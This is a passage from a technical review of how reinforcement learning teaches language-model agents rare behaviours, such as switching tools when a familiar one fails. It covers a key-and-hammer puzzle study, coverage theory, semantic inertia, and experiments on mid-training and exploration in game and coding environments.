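
Each model had 10.7 million parameters and learned from 9 million written-out games, seeing each one once. A scripted player produced the games. It always tried the usual tool first and, after each failure, switched with a probability equal to an ideal reasoner's belief that the rule had changed. If a share $\nu$ of chests are changed, Bayes' rule gives this belief after $k$ failures as

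$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

A changed chest always produces $k$ failures in a row, while a normal one does so with probability $0.2^k$. The belief that a chest has changed therefore rises quickly with each consecutive failure, even when changed chests are rare.

Suppose the agent has time for only one more try. The hammer works if the lock has changed, which has probability $\pi$. The key works if the lock is normal and the key doesn't jam, which has probability $0.8(1-\pi)$. These probabilities are equal when $1.8\pi = 0.8$, so the hammer is the better choice when $\pi$ exceeds about 0.44. The table shows the case where 5% of chests are changed.

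| Failures of the key | Belief that the lock changed | Key wins the last try | Hammer wins the last try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

An ideal agent with one try left uses the hammer after two failures but not after one. To make situations with one try left common, the researchers drew the move limit at random from four to seven.

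### From hedging to decisions

Before reinforcement learning, the models split their choices as the player in their corpus did. For chests that change 5% of the time, they gave the hammer a 22% probability after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly the ideal beliefs of 21% and 57%. But an agent on its last try does better to always pick the tool more likely to work. After two failures, always picking the hammer wins 57% of the time, while splitting choices 57 to 43 wins about 47%.

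The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on chests drawn from the same distribution as in the corpus. The hammer's share fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. For chests that change 30% of the time, where the hammer is already the better choice after one failure, its share at that point rose from 67% to 84%. Training moved the models toward the better action whether that meant using the hammer more or less, as it had made Schmied and colleagues' bandit agents less greedy. It closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the base models and the best possible policy. The models' probabilities became worse estimates of whether the lock had changed, because the reward depends only on the choice.

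In all these corpora, the player switched to the hammer often enough that the base models did too. To make the switch rare, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a second player, who kept using the key until it had failed four times. By then, an agent limited to seven moves has too few left to use the hammer and leave. Depending on the mixture, players chose the hammer after two failures in as many as one in 23 decisions or as few as one in 23,000.

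When the share was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. Training reduced the base models' already small probability of choosing the correct action, the hammer, by a quarter to a half. This happened because the hammer almost never won during training, while the key kept winning on normal chests.

### All or nothing

Each run covered nine rules, each linking a different obstacle to its usual tool. Of the 210 training runs across all levels of rarity, the agent learned to switch tools for none of the rules in 138, for all nine in 53, and for some in only 19. Identical settings could lead to opposite results, so a single run near the boundary is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can teach.

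In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It evidently learned a general skill of trying the alternative tool after the usual one fails, and success on some rules was enough to teach it this skill for all of them. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that one shared mechanism inside the network handles every rule, but they did not look for it.

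The trained model took an action that reward had never directly reinforced, so applying the reweighting view to each action's own starting probability would have given the wrong prediction. However, the base model already had the general skill and occasionally used it on other obstacles.

### Why groups matter more than attempts

A run's chance of learning the switch depends on how many successful groups it can expect, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches to the hammer and wins. Let $q_i$ be the base model's chance of doing this in one attempt at problem $i$. With groups of $N$ attempts and each problem presented $r$ times, the expected number is

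$$D = \sum_i r\big(1-(1-q_i)^N\big).$$

The researchers calculated $D$ from the base model before training and compared it with the outcomes of 400 runs. One run in ten learned the switch when $D$ was about 10, half did at about 35, and nine in ten did at about 80.

The number of attempts is a much worse guide. Every run in the next table made 102,400 attempts with the same ten base models, whose corpus showed the switch in one of 23 decisions. The third column gives the upper limit that the rules of the game place on the number of successful groups. Only 5% of chests are changed, and only half of the problems allow the six moves needed to win after two failures (two to pick up the tools, two to try the key and fail, one to use the hammer and one to leave).

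| Attempts per group | Problems seen | Most successful groups to expect | Runs that learned the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 640 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 160 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 40 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | 10 | 1 of 10 |

With groups of 256, nearly every suitable changed chest produces at least one win, and usually several. But the first win already makes the group's update favour the hammer, so the others add little. A larger group makes a rare win more likely on any one problem, but a fixed budget then covers fewer problems.

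### Budgets, repetition and restarts

A larger budget often let the models learn a switch that they had failed to learn on the standard one. With the switch in one in every 232 corpus decisions, the researchers gave ten runs four times the standard budget and another ten runs eight times. Fifteen of the 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. The count also implies that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the standard budget to have even odds of being learned.

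The extra groups can come from repeated problems. With groups of 256, presenting the same 400 problems eight times each raised the number of successful runs from one in ten to ten in ten. In another test, with groups of four and a fixed number of groups, repetition worked better than the formula predicted. Six of ten runs learned the switch when every problem was new, and all ten did when each problem appeared 32 times. The formula uses the base model's chance of winning, but that chance rises during training, and it rises fastest on problems the model has already practised. The models' chance of a winning switch also rose on 2,000 separate problems, so they weren't just memorising the ones they trained on.

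Restarting from the base model hurt. When the researchers divided one budget among one, two, four or eight fresh starts, the number of base models that learned the switch at least once fell from nine in ten to seven, five and three. The curve fitted to the 400 runs helps explain why:

$$P(\text{learns}) = 1-\exp\!\big(-e^{-5.75+3.47\log_{10} D}\big).$$

Doubling $D$ nearly triples the quantity $e^{-5.75+3.47\log_{10}D}$. If each successful group were an independent chance for learning to begin, the quantity would only double. Successes within one run therefore build on one another, and a restart loses that progress.

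### What the puzzle leaves out

The researchers varied the training recipe in twelve ways, including the optimizer, the learning rate and the model's size, and in every case the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems. But a lower learning rate raised the threshold of 35 two- or threefold, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. The fitted curve also failed to predict results for model sizes that were not used to fit it, so this threshold is unlikely to apply to a commercial agent.

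The largest model had 85 million parameters, the language had 108 words, and the only conflict between the prior and the environment was over whether the agent should switch tools after its own failures. The game also listed the valid actions at every step. A coding agent whose usual command fails has to come up with the alternative itself, and it may be far less likely to do that than to pick the second of two tools.

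The conflict was also mild because the corpus and the training environment had the same share of changed chests, so reinforcement learning never had to correct a false belief about how common they are. A library update, by contrast, can make the familiar call wrong every time. If the model ever tries the new call, that change could be easier to learn, because the old call would stop earning rewards.

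Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary pretraining, on single decisions from the game. After one failure, its final version switched 95% of the time for rules with a weak prior and 74% for rules with a strong one. But it won only 60% of complete games on normal obstacles, mostly because it wrote invalid actions. The researchers therefore could not use it for reinforcement learning.

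### The cost of finding a rare response

Theory supports the idea that rare actions are expensive to learn. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient that compares the base model with $\pi^*$, the ideal learner under a KL penalty:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

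If the ideal learner gives a response half the time and the base model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio is 5,000. In the worst case, any algorithm provably needs a number of samples that grows with this ratio, up to a limit set by the penalty, unless it tests a large share of all possible responses. The proof uses a case where one good response is hidden among many. An algorithm can either search blindly through the model's possible parameter settings, which takes exponentially longer as the number of parameters grows, or keep sampling from the base model until the good response appears.

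The bound applies to samples and computing time, but the number of rewards needed can be much smaller. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many responses but requests rewards mainly for those that differ enough from the ones already scored. This would help when a person has to judge each response. It helps less when a program does the scoring, as in most agent training, because running the attempts then takes most of the computing time.

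Their results also suggest why tasks with several steps might be easier than the bound implies. If the ideal policy also has a certain form, an algorithm that explores one step at a time needs an amount of exploration that depends on how rare each step is, rather than how rare the whole sequence is. In the earlier example of ten decisive tokens, it could find each token separately instead of waiting for all ten to occur together. The algorithm must be able to return to intermediate states, which is simple in a puzzle but often impossible on a live website. The proofs also assume a simplified model, like a network where training changes only the last layer.

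A base model's coverage comes from its pretraining. According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and coverage improves faster than the prediction loss itself. This is encouraging for tasks that resemble the training text, but not for tasks where the environment contradicts the prior, because the text mostly shows the action that no longer works.

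The theory mainly describes how long it takes to find a good response, whereas the puzzle experiments also show how many successes GRPO needs afterwards. Training can also make success less likely before the first success occurs. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a model with only two possible responses, in which the chance of success stays at its starting value until the first success. In the key-and-hammer game, the chance fell during that period because the key kept winning.

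The same work proposes supplying guided attempts when an entire group fails. If each of four guided attempts has at least a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is at least $1-0.8^4$, or 59%, however rare success is without guidance. Making a model's word choices more varied helps less. *POPE* (2026) tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on hard mathematics problems, and the share of problems with no correct answer in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

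### Familiar words with new rules

Large models often fail to act on a rule that contradicts their prior, even when they can read the rule. In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules are blocks of text on the board, such as "Wall is Stop", and the player can change the rules by pushing the blocks. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the game to study what they call semantic inertia, the tendency of a word's usual meaning to override a rule in the prompt. The rules agreed with common sense in one group of 45 levels and contradicted it in another 45, with rules such as "Lava is Safe".

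| Player | Levels solved, familiar rules | Levels solved, contradicting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to play | 71% | 31% |
| People who watched a tutorial | 96% | 82% |

People also did worse when the rules were strange, but both models' success fell by more than three-quarters. The models did better when they wrote a program to choose the moves, perhaps because a programmer can give a variable named "wall" any property.

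Xu and colleagues also report that larger models have more semantic inertia, based on the probabilities that models give to a rule-based next move and a common-sense one. With rules described in ordinary language, Llama-3-70B favoured the common-sense move more than its 8-billion-parameter version did. The preference reversed when the researchers wrote the rules as code. Size was not a disadvantage in actual play, where Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 7% of the contradicting levels and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 2%.

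Their remedy was supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a level's rules as a program, using about 600 pairs of examples that each showed one map under two contradictory sets of rules. Because the same map needs a different program under each set, the model has to read the rules and can't rely on the map's appearance. An ordinary search algorithm then used the program to choose moves. The system solved 34 of the 45 contradicting levels, compared with 27 after standard fine-tuning. On the familiar levels, the two methods differed by only two levels. The experiment shows that suitable examples can weaken a contradicted prior in a pretrained model, but it did not test training with reward.

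### Terminal agents with broken assumptions

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve, found an unstated assumption behind each solution, and changed the environment so that the assumption no longer held. For example, they might make a normally writable folder read-only. They kept the instructions the same and checked that the old solution failed and that another one worked. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%.

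Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, with the results below.

| Training | Success on unchanged tasks | Success on changed tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 0.20 |
| GRPO, unchanged tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 0.20 |
| GRPO, half of the tasks changed | 56.2% | 27.6% | 0.49 |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 0.49 |
| ECHO, unchanged tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 0.38 |

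Singh and colleagues emphasise that GRPO on unchanged tasks widened the gap between the two success rates from 29.2 to 45.8 points. But the ratio between them stayed the same, so the agent became better at the tasks without becoming relatively worse at coping with a broken assumption. When the training tasks included broken assumptions, GRPO improved the ratio a great deal. We would expect this from the puzzle experiments, since an agent that already solves 7% of changed tasks should produce a fair number of successful groups.

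ECHO, a newer training method, raised success on changed tasks to 26.3% without training on them, so practice with changed environments is not the only way to improve. Noticing the change is usually not the hardest part. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

### Notes from failed attempts

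Training can stall when an agent keeps repeating a reasonable first guess. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The agent's instructions are to focus on a red light bulb and then turn it on, but the bulb is in another room. The agent tries to focus on it anyway, fails, and does the same in later attempts, because GRPO provides only a score and no explanation of what went wrong.

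The EMPO² method has the model write a short tip after each attempt, for example that it searched the kitchen and bathroom without finding a green wire. In some later attempts, the model sees up to ten relevant tips, which make success more likely, the equivalent of a win in the puzzle experiments. The training program sometimes removes the tips from the prompt before updating the model, so that successful actions become more likely even without them. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states encourages further exploration.

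On unseen variants of the training tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged −61.3 before training, 33.2 after GRPO and 75.9 after EMPO², on a scale from −100 to 100. The trained model had no tips during the test. On the circuit-building task, it scored 15.1 after GRPO and 94.3 after EMPO². EMPO²'s advantage over GRPO was much smaller in WebShop, where GRPO already scored 79.3 and EMPO² scored 88.3, and there was no advantage on one of the paint-mixing tasks.

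These tasks test poor exploration more than a false belief, since a bulb in another room barely contradicts the model's prior. EMPO² might also be less useful against strong priors because, to keep training stable, it ignores tokens that the model would be very unlikely to write without the tips. Those tokens could include the actions that a strong prior suppresses.

### Learning hidden rules without changing the weights

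An agent can also leave its prior unchanged and keep a separate record of how the current environment works. This helps in ALFWorld, the household simulator, where an agent has to stand in front of an object before using it. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (2026) points out that an agent that doesn't know this often gets only the reply "Nothing happened".

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that leaves the language model's weights unchanged and stores rules in the form "under this condition, this action has this result". When an outcome contradicts the model's prediction, the system proposes an explanation and tests it. A rule can influence later actions only after several independent tests support it, and the system narrows or withdraws the rule if counterexamples appear.

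The researchers tested EvoBelief with Claude Haiku 4.5 in a grid world with a locked red door and three keys. The red key is a decoy, and the key that works changes without warning after the 20th of 40 episodes. In one version, the agent can pick up the target box only when the door is shut and its hands are empty. A control system with the same language model but no learned rules never succeeded in that version, while EvoBelief succeeded in 62% of episodes before the key changed and 95% afterwards. The researchers had also used those random seeds to develop the system, but on new seeds, averaged over the versions tested, it solved 69.6% of episodes against 1.3% for the control. Its success fell to about the control's level when the researchers disabled either its experiments or its learned rules.

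The system around the model accounts for much of the result. In the grid world, ordinary code derives the rules from recorded actions and plans with them, so the result doesn't show that Claude Haiku 4.5 can overcome its own prior. The learned rules also describe only one environment, so an agent in a new one has to start testing again.

Reinforcement learning could instead teach a model the general skill of working out hidden rules. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 grid puzzles with hidden rules and tested it on 17 games with different rules. Its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, on a scale where 100 roughly matches human efficiency. A 9-billion-parameter model did not improve. Discovering the rules was only part of the larger model's difficulty. In a separate test before training, telling it the rules raised its score only from 8.0 to 10.1. The same help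 raised Claude Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8.

The rules in those puzzles were new to the agents but did not contradict common sense. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes games whose rules do contradict it. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. Training on some of these games and testing on others would show whether reinforcement learning can make a large model rely less on its expectations in general, as it made the small models switch tools on all nine obstacles.

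## Does changing the model before reinforcement learning raise what it can reach?

In the key-and-hammer experiments, reinforcement learning taught the switch when it had appeared often enough in the pretraining games and usually failed when it hadn't. A developer could therefore add examples of a useful behaviour before reward training begins, through mid-training or supervised fine-tuning. But the extra training might raise only the model's starting score, not the score it can reach through reinforcement learning. It also uses computing time that could have gone into more reinforcement learning. A fair test compares models after the same reward training or, better, after the same total computing time.

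### How much exposure a skill needs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran such tests on models with 100 million parameters. All the training text was arithmetic word problems written by a program. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities that depend on one another, and the number of arithmetic operations in the graph sets the problem's difficulty. A template then turns the graph into a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, so the researchers could vary difficulty and setting separately. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

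In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then applied GRPO. On new problems in the same range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42% when GRPO used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve. Training on much easier or much harder problems gave less reliable gains. Results from the same base model can therefore support either the reweighting view or the extension view, depending on the problems used for training and testing.

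A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining text used a particular story setting. Problems in the more common setting had up to 20 operations, while those in the rarer one had only two. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at every difficulty. When the rarer setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining text or less, the model did not learn to solve longer problems in that setting. At 1% it did, even with 20 operations. The model had learned the vocabulary and the simplest steps in pretraining, and it learned to combine them through reinforcement learning.

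The 1% threshold probably depends on the amount of reinforcement learning, which the researchers held fixed here. In the key-and-hammer experiments, larger budgets and repeated problems let models learn from rarer examples.

To test mid-training, Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute between next-token prediction on solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and reinforcement learning with GRPO on problems of the same difficulty. They counted each token of a reinforcement learning attempt as 5/3 of a mid-training token, because the model has to write the attempt as well as learn from it. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone. Using four-fifths of the compute for mid-training gave the highest pass@1 at 11 to 14 operations, but the best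 results on the hardest problems came from using four-fifths for reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that preparation can be worth the effort, but the conditions were favourable because the mid-training text contained correct solutions to exactly the kind of problem the model later trained on. A program can generate any number of correct solutions to arithmetic problems, but nobody has an equally easy way to produce them for a web agent's tasks.

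### From chess games to chess puzzles

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied every stage of training in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

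Over 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt as

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss on unseen games, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C$ is the computation used for reinforcement learning. The function $f$ gives the score at a reference amount of computation $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the gain from each further tenfold increase in $C$.

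Models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning. This rank correlation strengthened from −0.93 at the smallest reference amount of reinforcement learning to −0.99 at the largest. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was still useful after better pretraining. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation to spend on it rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

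Pass@16, by contrast, hardly changed during reinforcement learning in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Additional pretraining was often a better way to raise it. To find out why, Shen and colleagues compared the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the fine-tuned model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. These gains and losses partly cancel out in pass@16.

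Shen and colleagues describe moves with a probability below 5% as nearly absent, but repeated sampling could have found some of these moves without any reward training. A move with a probability of 4%, for example, would appear at least once in 64 samples 93% of the time. Their finding still counts against a simple version of the reweighting view, in which training strengthens all of the starting model's preferences uniformly.

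A smaller test suggests that the link with pretraining loss also holds outside chess. The researchers took 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, saved between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens into largely mathematical pretraining, and gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher and improved faster.

### Starting reward training early

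Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, skipped the fine-tuning stage. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and ran reinforcement learning (GRPO) on checkpoints saved during pretraining. Starting from the checkpoint at only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. Some runs that started between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens did not improve. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although the model saw no worked solutions during reinforcement learning.

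GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the pretrained model. When the model was first fine-tuned on solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety reported by Yue and colleagues comes from the earlier fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning itself.

That conclusion goes too far. Fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 a good deal, so reinforcement learning had less left to gain, and both routes ended at a similar level. Yue and colleagues also saw pass@256 fall in a Qwen2.5 base model they had not fine-tuned, and Zhao and colleagues saw pass@64 fall in models they had pretrained themselves. These results fit better with the idea that any earlier training on questions with solutions can have this effect, even if developers don't call it fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues' pretraining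 data contained many such pairs, and Qwen's may have too.

Part of the early gain may also come from learning how to present an answer. The untrained versions could not follow instructions reliably, so the researchers gave them eight worked examples in the prompt. The trained models received no examples, but they had earned a reward during training for using the right format.

On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than fine-tuning. The researchers tried two changes to pretraining. A model with four times as many parameters started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small model. Adding 10 billion math-rich tokens to the small model's pretraining substantially increased its gain.

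Fine-tuning on demonstrations still gave a higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning when each problem had about 23 different solutions. But fine-tuning lowered scores on tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Averaging the updates from the two methods at every step preserved those other abilities and gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, though it lowered pass@1.

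### Predicting which model will learn

A developer with several candidate models would like to know which will gain most before paying for reinforcement learning. The chess results suggest choosing the one with the lowest pretraining loss. *The Coverage Principle* explains why this can go wrong. It measures coverage with

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

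where $\pi_D$ is the distribution of the training data and $\hat\pi$ is the model. This is the share of responses in the data that the model produces at least $N$ times too rarely, so lower is better. Loss depends on the average logarithm of the same ratio, and an average can hide a few extreme failures.

Suppose the data contain one correct solution to each problem. Model A writes that solution one time in eight on every problem. Model B writes it almost every time on 97% of the problems and about once in a trillion attempts on the rest. B has a lower average loss than A, about 0.8 compared with 2.1, and a much higher pass@1. Yet within 64 attempts A solves almost every problem, while B still solves only 97%. Reinforcement learning could improve A on every problem, but it would have no correct solutions from B to reward on the remaining 3%.

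In an experiment on reasoning about graphs, the average gap between model and data kept shrinking during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted pass@N better than the gap did when $N$ was large. But the proofs are about drawing $N$ responses and keeping the best, and the link to methods such as GRPO is still partly conjecture.

Nobody can calculate coverage for ordinary pretraining data, because the true probability of each text is unknown. Pass@k is a practical substitute. Bansal and colleagues found that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also had a higher pass@k after it.

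Loss was a good guide in the chess study, probably because all the models had learned from the same kind of text, so a model with lower loss was better in every respect. Loss is a poorer guide when the training data differ. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, developed a mid-training mixture for NVIDIA's coding agents. Mid-training lowered the models' loss on unseen code and on records of agents at work, but these losses did not track later results closely enough to help choose between recipes, so the team relied on short trial runs of fine-tuning. In another chess study, with a 7-billion-parameter language model, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, also found useful predictors after fine-tuning, including benchmark scores and the rate of hallucinated claims.

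OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. The evaluator METR used that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If the relationship found in chess holds at the scale of the newest commercial models, new base models should reach higher scores with the same amount of reinforcement learning. But OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so the figures are weak evidence about coverage in environments very different from code.

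### Teaching an agent to read its environment

Some environments present their states in a form that a model has rarely seen. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with perplexity. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, each cell of the grid holds one of seven symbols, so guessing evenly among them would give a perplexity of 7. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a perplexity of 163.9 because it assigned probability to text that never appears on the board. Its perplexity was 187.1 in FrozenLake, which has six possible symbols, and 15.5 in a small Sudoku, which has five. In ALFWorld and WebShop, which describe their states in ordinary English, it was 6.0 and 11.7.

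Reinforcement learning with PPO raised both pass@1 and pass@8 in the two English-language environments. In the symbolic games, pass@1 usually improved while pass@8 often fell, a pattern the researchers call exploration collapse. To counter this, they use SPA to prepare the model before the same reinforcement learning. The table gives pass@8 as a percentage.

| Model | Sokoban: untrained | Sokoban: RL | Sokoban: SPA | FrozenLake: untrained | FrozenLake: RL | FrozenLake: SPA |
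|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 25.8 | 35.9 | 45.3 | 32.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 47.3 | 34.0 | 69.5 | 49.2 | 30.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.9 | 35.5 | 58.2 | 26.9 | 16.0 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 33.2 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 41.0 | 24.6 | 71.1 |

The collapse is less general than the paper's summary suggests. In Sokoban, pass@8 rose for two of the four models, barely changed for a third and fell clearly only for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In FrozenLake, pass@8 fell for all four. In Sudoku, three models never succeeded before training, and ordinary reinforcement learning left all four at or near zero.

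SPA works in four steps:

1. The model plays the game. Before each move, it writes down the current state and the state it expects next.
2. A program replaces both descriptions with the true states from the simulator.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on these corrected records, including the moves it chose.
4. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows, with a prompt that also lists the coordinates of important objects.

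In Sokoban, SPA raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's pass@1 to 59.8%, compared with 25.6% for reinforcement learning alone. Chen and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately.

| Training in Sokoban | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 25.6 | 34.0 |
| RL with coordinates in the prompt | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| State-prediction fine-tuning, then RL without coordinates | 36.3 | 40.6 |
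| SPA | 59.8 | 69.5 |
| SPA without correcting the states | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| SPA with records of random moves | 20.2 | 50.0 |

The coordinates account for 27 of the 34 points gained in pass@1, but they change the model's input rather than the model itself. The fine-tuning contributed more to pass@8 and accounted for most of the gain in FrozenLake, where reinforcement learning reached 22.1% alone, 27.6% with coordinates and 70.9% after SPA's fine-tuning.

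That fine-tuning at first made the agent worse at FrozenLake. Before any reinforcement learning, it cut pass@1 from 18.6% to 9.8% and pass@8 from 51.2% to 43.8%, both measured with coordinates. A developer who chose a starting model by either score would have rejected the version that later did far better. Pass@k is an unreliable guide when the preparation teaches something the agent has not yet learned to use.

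The model never became a good simulator of Sokoban. It predicted the next state correctly 31.9% of the time after fine-tuning and about 46.6% later in reinforcement learning. The predictions still seem to have helped. In the version without coordinates, removing them but keeping the written plans cut pass@1 from 36.3% to 25.6%, the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents trained with SPA also searched more selectively. They visited 25 different Sokoban states, compared with 40 for agents without the preparation, but 48% of the states they visited lay on a successful path, compared with 12.5% for the other agents.

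All of these scores come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The method also needs the simulator's true states, which a puzzle can supply but a live website usually can't. In ALFWorld, SPA raised the smallest Qwen model's pass@1 from 30.4% to 52.1%, which suggests that the benefit is not limited to symbolic grids.

### Two opposite results in FrozenLake

Zhu and colleagues' experiments with longer tasks also included FrozenLake, and their trained agents stayed ahead of the base models at up to 128 attempts. They mainly used GRPO, while Chen and colleagues mainly used PPO, but GRPO alone does not prevent the collapse. When Chen and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct without any preparation, both pass@1 and pass@8 dropped to zero.

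An unfamiliar state format doesn't fully explain it either. Adding coordinates to FrozenLake's states cut their perplexity from 187.1 to 15.4, but after reinforcement learning with coordinates, three of the four models had a lower pass@8 than before training. The fourth, Qwen2.5-3B, improved from 26.9% to 35.5%.

The starting model is the more likely cause. Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which are larger and newer than any model that Chen and colleagues trained. GPT-OSS-20B solved every one of Chen and colleagues' FrozenLake puzzles within eight attempts without extra training, so model strength matters a great deal in this game. A stronger model succeeds in more varied ways early on, so training rewards more than one strategy and is less likely to narrow the agent to a single brittle plan. The two studies may also have used different grids, turn limits and rules for slippery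 ice. Training Qwen3-4B in Chen and colleagues' version of the game would separate the effect of the model from the effects of these other differences.

### Mid-training for search and coding agents

Agent developers often mid-train on hundreds of billions of tokens, and Singhal and colleagues note that they sometimes use more than a trillion. Su and colleagues argue that general-purpose models lack the right inductive biases for agents. They trained AgentFounder on 200 billion tokens of agent data and related text with a 32,000-token context, then on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data with longer contexts. The finished agent scored 39.9% on BrowseComp and 72.8% on GAIA, a test for general assistants.

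Producing the data took few resources because none of the synthesis called a real tool. For one part of the data, a language model turned collected facts into a difficult question, then wrote a plan and a first search. Another model judged whether that search was likely to find the facts. These examples can teach an agent how to begin, but not what to do when the search returns nothing useful.

AgentFounder's headline scores don't isolate the effect of mid-training, because the competing agents used different models and data. Su and colleagues' comparison with an ordinary base model is a better test of that effect, but it involved no reinforcement learning, and their mid-trained models had been trained on many more tokens as well as different ones.

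Singhal and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the data's content. Their mixture consists mostly of real software projects, with code changes, discussions and build logs, and about a tenth of it records agents at work. They mid-trained one version of a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of the full mixture and another on the same amount without the agent records, then gave both identical fine-tuning. The model scored 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified with the full mixture, 60.5% without the agent records and 59.7% with no mid-training, so most of the gain came from the agent records rather than the additional tokens. The score also depended on which parts of the records the model was trained to predict. In an earlier version of the recipe, training it to predict the tools' outputs as well as the agent's own turns cut the score from 37.8% to 27.5%.

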